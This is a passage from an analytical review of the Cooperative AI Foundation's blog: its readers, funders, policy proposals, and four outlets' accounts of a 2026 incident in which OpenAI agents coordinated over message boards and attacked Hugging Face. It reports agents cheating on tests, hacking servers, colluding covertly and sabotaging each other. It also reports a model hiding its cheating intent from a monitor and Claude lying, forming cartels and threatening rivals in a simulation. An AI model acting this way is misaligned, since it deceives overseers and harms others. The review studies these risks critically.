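There is also little evidence yet that shutdowns select for persistence. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared an earlier message board without noticing it, and agents later set up another. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents on the new board came from runs that began after OpenAI had erased the old messages. Similar models facing similar tasks could have had the same idea again. Anderson also worries that future models may learn from accounts of the incident, which is possible but so far conjecture.

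### Training against one failure can worsen another

The last lesson is about how companies train agents to work together. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to the group in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation from a researcher but didn't investigate it. If this explanation is right, teaching agents to cooperate on ordinary work may also make them easier to recruit for something harmful.

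Making agents better at resisting hostile agents has its own risks. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of a later model. This case is the best evidence for any of the trade-offs Anderson describes, although we can't tell how much each kind of training contributed.

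In another experiment, Anthropic gave several Claude agents a shared piece of software and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often sabotaged one another's work. Nobody had trained them to be aggressive for the experiment, but they had incompatible instructions and pursued them too hard.

Anderson also predicts that agents might hide their contributions if developers reward each one for its share of a team's success. Anderson doubts that a second AI can solve such problems by grading the agents, because they could learn to hide bad behaviour from it. An experiment that Vaid cites offers some evidence for this. Developers penalised a model when a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

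### What should researchers test?

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Foundation's Cecilia Tilli argues that simple games are a poor guide to the dangers of AI agents interacting. This is because the prisoner's dilemma is probably in language models' training data, and the models may react to how a researcher words the game or behave differently when they recognise a test. Tilli adds that a model might cooperate simply because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, and that a better model might then defect.

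Tilli wants researchers to measure properties of agents and work out how each affects the outcome when agents interact. The article groups these properties under motivation, understanding of others, communication, response to social norms and strategic skill. For example, researchers could use many tasks to test whether an agent keeps promises when doing so is against its interests. Tilli would still use games to check predictions.

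This is a fair criticism of relying on games alone, but measuring agents one at a time has a similar weakness. In Vaid's experiments, a model that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Tilli acknowledges that a property may appear in one group but not another. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later academic version of the argument, includes properties that appear only when agents interact.

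### Proposals for companies and governments

The blog's policy ideas have changed little in two years. The foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, from September 2024, argues that society can't govern interacting agents without ways to identify and track them and to test them together. It also predicts that competition will push companies to reduce human oversight, because agents act faster when they don't wait for approval.

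The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) applies this to two international debates, one about "red lines" (uses or behaviours of AI that no one should allow) and one about how to report serious incidents. In both, the Foundation wants authorities to monitor groups of agents as well as individual models, since several harmless-looking actions can add up to serious harm. It doesn't say who would monitor a group whose agents belong to different companies, when each company sees only its own part.

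In September 2026 the Foundation published a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Foundation's summary, *New Memo*, lists five areas for action.

| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents and registries of models |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment |
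| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread |
| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour |

These name real tools, but the summary gives no deadlines or technical standards. It addresses AI developers, companies that deploy agents, evaluators, policymakers and regulators without giving each a separate task. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not settled which of them should carry out each action and planned a later seminar on the question.

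Others have made more specific suggestions. AI Frontiers describes an ID scheme that works like a car's number plate. An independent registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person without revealing that person's name in every transaction. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

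Of the five areas, IDs would have added little in the OpenAI case, because the agents all belonged to one company. Monitoring might have helped, but OpenAI had chosen to switch it off, so a rule about when companies may do that would have mattered more than a better monitor. A reporting channel that agents could use might also be worth trying. Wijk and colleagues found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and some of those saw no easy way to do it.

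Better tests are probably the easiest place to start. Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models. Companies could now add a simple test based on Vaid's experiments, showing an agent a teammate's successful cheat and checking whether the agent copies it.

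## Whom are they written for, and what viewpoint do they take?

The blog's main readers are probably researchers who already work on cooperative AI and students who would like to. The Foundation doesn't seem to have described its readers anywhere, so this is an inference from the posts. The writers lean towards game theory, prefer to change the rules agents play by, and see cooperation as a danger as well as a goal. Most of them have some connection with the Foundation, which has close ties to Google DeepMind. The blog's sharpest criticism concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, so the blog doesn't show how the Foundation would treat a similar incident at Google DeepMind.

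### The likely readers

Students and early-career researchers are the easiest group to identify, because many posts offer them something to apply for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 177 applications for what turned out to be 16 places. The Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) gives 240 for 14 places, so the success rate fell from 9 per cent to about 6. The Foundation puts the growth in applications at 35 per cent, but it may have been higher, since the trustees' report for 2024 lists only 150 applicants in the first round.

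The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* interview from July 2026 is also for people starting out. Niklas Lauffer, a fellow who had just finished a PhD at Berkeley and was about to join Google DeepMind, advises newcomers to look for mentors, email younger researchers as well as senior ones, and start on a concrete project. Lauffer also criticizes AI testing in general, because developers can train their models to do well on fixed tests, and wants more tests in which other agents react to what the model does.

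The interview ends with an invitation to join the mailing list for news of fellowship calls. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), a report on an event for more than 65 students and early-career people, ends with a similar invitation. So the newsletter probably has much the same readers as these posts.

The funding news and technical articles are mainly for established researchers. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. The post listed the deadline as 9 August but the Foundation's homepage listed 8 August, so applicants needed to check. The technical articles can be hard for outsiders to follow. Anderson, for example, uses "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and "steganographic" (hidden inside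 ordinary-looking messages) without defining either.

Policymakers are a smaller audience. The Cooperative AI Foundation offered its 2025 report partly as a basis for policymakers' work, and the governance memo of September 2026 is also for them. The blog and newsletter offer little to people who want a digest of AI news or to companies that want instructions for using agents safely. Beginners would do better with the Foundation's online course than with the blog.

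### Changing the rules

The Foundation starts from the view that alignment (making each AI system do what its owner wants) isn't enough. Cecilia Tilli argues this in *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, which she wrote in 2024 while working for the Foundation. Two aligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma can still leave both their owners worse off.

This explains why the blog's authors so often try to redesign the interaction. Tewolde's contracts and mediators and Oesterheld's split tournament leave the players as selfish as before but change which actions benefit them. The Cooperative AI Foundation also considers a thorough grounding in game theory and in how agents learn to be essential for success in the field.

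Some of the work focuses on the agents instead of changing the rules. Tilli's later article is about measuring agents, and the Foundation calls the properties the article describes a top research priority. One of the 2026 fellows will look inside models for the circuits that let agents coordinate secretly. Another will build decoy agents to find out which other agents are willing to collude.

The Foundation chooses what to fund in a way that is common in effective altruism. On its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation sets out three tests:

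- **Importance:** would the research help make advanced AI more cooperative, for everyone's benefit?
- **Neglectedness:** would someone else do it anyway?
- **Tractability:** is progress likely?

The second test differs most from ordinary academic practice. If several groups are already racing to solve a problem because it matters, the Foundation has less reason to fund another group. The test also gives the Foundation a reason to present multi-agent problems as overlooked, a claim that has become harder to argue now that Google DeepMind is helping to fund research on them.

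The Cooperative AI Foundation seems aware that its outlook may become outdated. In a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), it said that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected and that its research priorities, and even its understanding of cooperative AI, "may need to evolve".

The charity appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive, starting in October 2026. Fernández Ashman (2026) writes in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Goebelbecker had worked on strategy for two years at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but doesn't mention any plans for the blog.

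### Could better cooperation make AI more dangerous?

Many of the skills that help agents cooperate could also help them do harm. The ability to make binding promises also allows binding threats, understanding what others want helps with manipulation as well as bargaining, and punishment can be used for extortion as well as to uphold fair rules. *7 Back-fire Risks*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, covers all three, along with opponent shaping, the subject of the blog's first article.

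Tilli recalls thinking that a list of such skills sounded dangerous on first reading, and still thinks so. But Tilli argues that others are developing these skills anyway, so the field should study them and encourage their good uses. The Foundation calls this differential progress, meaning that it wants faster progress on skills that reliably help everyone than on skills that are equally useful for deception or coercion. Its course compares this to having seat belts ready before fast cars.

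The principle is sensible but hard to apply. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that nobody yet knows clearly what differential progress would mean for cooperative AI, or how to distinguish cooperation from collusion technically. In practice, researchers consider the risks when they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and the course recommends asking safety-minded colleagues. That leaves much of the judgment to people who want the work to go ahead. Researchers also have good reason to study a dangerous skill that others are developing, but this doesn't give them a good reason to improve it.

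A commenter on Tilli's post raised the related worry that making models more cooperative could break safety plans that might work only if AI systems don't collude, such as having one model monitor another. Tilli agreed and replied that detecting and preventing collusion was a priority in the Foundation's grant call at the time. This shows that the Foundation takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the field reduces the risk overall. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders made them defer to the group in the Hugging Face attack. If that is correct, it gives the commenter's worry some support.

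Tilli, posting as c tilli, also answered the commenter who had asked what guarantees that a very advanced AI would be rational. Tilli replied that nothing does, but that the field's point is that even rational, aligned systems could produce bad outcomes together. This is a fair defence of the field's premise, but a weaker defence of results such as Tewolde's theorem, which depend on agents following their own interests.

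### Is this a separate problem from alignment?

A more basic doubt is whether these problems need their own field. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, they could perhaps settle disputes as people do now, through negotiation, contracts and courts. The most useful research would then make each system reliable or improve those institutions. The Foundation can answer that people still fail to agree on climate change despite having good lawyers, and that AI agents may act too fast for courts to keep up.

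The incidents of 2026 don't settle this in the Foundation's favour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company, and many were already looking for ways to cheat, so better alignment of each agent might have prevented the attack. The case for a separate field is strongest when agents have different owners. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, acknowledges that most current cases involve teams of agents controlled by one owner. The German petrol stations are an exception, but much of the argument still rests on a prediction about how people will use agents.

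### Who writes, who advises and who pays

Most of the blog's research articles come from people the Foundation employs or supports. Tewolde was in the first group of PhD fellows, and Low and Duys built Habermolt on a fellowship that the Foundation helped to fund. The Foundation promises its 2026 fellows more opportunities to share their research on its website, so one purpose of the site is to publicise fellows' work.

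The same people often appear in several roles. Vincent Conitzer, an adviser to the Foundation, supervises two of the first 16 fellows, and Jakob Foerster, another adviser, supervises two of the next 14. Five of the Foundation's seven current advisers and two of its five trustees co-wrote the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. One of the first fellows, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at the Foundation when it announced the awards. The Foundation mentioned this in Smith's profile and said that staff and outside experts had assessed applications, but it didn't explain how they had handled a colleague's application.

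Some of this is hard to avoid in a field that Lauffer describes as still relatively small. It probably affects which subjects the blog covers more than whether its claims are true. Low and Duys were frank about Habermolt's weaknesses, for instance. But none of the titles in the blog's index suggests an article by someone who doubts the field is worthwhile.

The trustees don't all think alike. In *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, Norman and Hammond (2025) hoped that Tang, who joined in May 2025, would help guide the Foundation's research on human cooperation. Tang uses a gym comparison to warn about the kind of delegation that Habermolt allows.

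The trustees also link the charity to its funders. Jesse Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures, the charity's main funder. Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel work at Google DeepMind. According to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025), Graepel co-wrote two papers that launched the field and now leads a team working on "post-AGI futures", meaning life after AI can match people at most kinds of thinking.

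Google DeepMind is also a partner. It launched the June 2026 funding call with the Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation) and ARIA (a British government agency that funds ambitious research), with support from Google's charitable arm, and announced it the same day in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The call, reproduced in *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Technion, an Israeli university, lists three papers that inspired it. The first is by Google DeepMind, which suggests that the company influenced the questions as well as backing the fund. In August 2025 the blog also announced a new version of Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating groups of agents.

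Anderson's article is the best evidence that such ties don't stop the blog from publishing criticism of AI companies. Anderson criticises OpenAI's conduct and argues that AI companies underestimate the risk of many copies of an AI failing at once. Anderson finds Anthropic's August 2026 risk report generally thoughtful, but expects many of its arguments to fail as models improve. The Foundation published this although one of its advisers works at OpenAI and one of its affiliates works at Anthropic.

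Google DeepMind wasn't involved in the three incidents Anderson discusses, so leaving it out was reasonable. But readers can't tell from the article whether the Foundation would be as blunt about a company that employs two of its trustees and shares a funding call with it.

### How they compare with other newsletters

Three better-known publications are useful for comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, sends a monthly newsletter. Its subscriber counts vary. The sign-up page gives "40,000+" in one place and "70,000+" in another, though the larger figure may include other mailing lists. The August 2026 issue, *The most urgent warning shot yet*, gives "60,000+", and *Dangerously close*, a month later, gives "50,000+".

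The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, says readers need no technical background to follow its newsletter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, writes long, numbered weekly posts on almost everything in AI, from new models and tests to copyright and deepfakes.

| Publication | Frequency | Public archive | Subject | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's blog | Irregular | Yes | Its own research, funding and events | Researchers and applicants |
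| Foundation's newsletter | Unknown | None found | Probably funding and events | Probably the same people |
| Future of Life Institute | Monthly | Yes | AI policy, news and its own campaigns | Concerned members of the public |
| Center for AI Safety | About every two weeks in August 2026 | Yes | AI news, safety and policy | Non-specialists |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Weekly, with extra posts | Yes | Nearly all AI news | People who follow AI closely |

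The Cooperative AI Foundation posts to its blog irregularly. Apart from an updated list of grants, the blog's index shows one post between January and May 2026, then eleven between 8 June and 9 September.

### Four accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute covered it on 1 August in a two-paragraph alert with a clear political message. The institute described a single escaped model, because OpenAI had not yet revealed how the agents had worked together. It noted that the same acts by a person would be a crime, then presented its chief executive's argument that AI must stay under human control.

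The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* gave more background, including similar break-ins by Anthropic's models. It argued that AI is improving faster than computer security, so more escapes are likely unless companies slow down. After OpenAI researchers described the message boards at a conference on 5 August, *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* explained how the first board seems to have begun. Researchers had failed to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to ask other models for the file. The same issue covered the reaction in Congress.

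Mowshowitz wrote several long posts and then a summary in three lengths. The summary, *What Happened*, goes through the events step by step and blames OpenAI's safety culture. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that when OpenAI found out on 4 July that its models had hacked an internal server, it repaired the server and carried on training the same models. Mowshowitz considers this worse than the attack itself. The post also proposes remedies, such as rewarding a model for explaining that a task can't be done.

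Anderson's article came out on 26 August, later than the others. Anderson writes the least about the sequence of events and nothing about new laws or a slowdown, but the most about why it mattered that there were many agents. Anderson mentions that some models had contact with the group during training but doesn't expect this to have had a large effect, whereas Mowshowitz fears that it could have corrupted OpenAI's later models. Who is right depends partly on whether OpenAI went back to earlier versions of all the models involved, and Mowshowitz could find no public answer.

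According to all four accounts, the agents wanted the answers to a test, though Wijk and colleagues found that this wasn't their main aim. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 80 AI is assisting cyberattacks* covered that investigation. Judging by their titles, none of the Foundation's next four posts returned to the incident.
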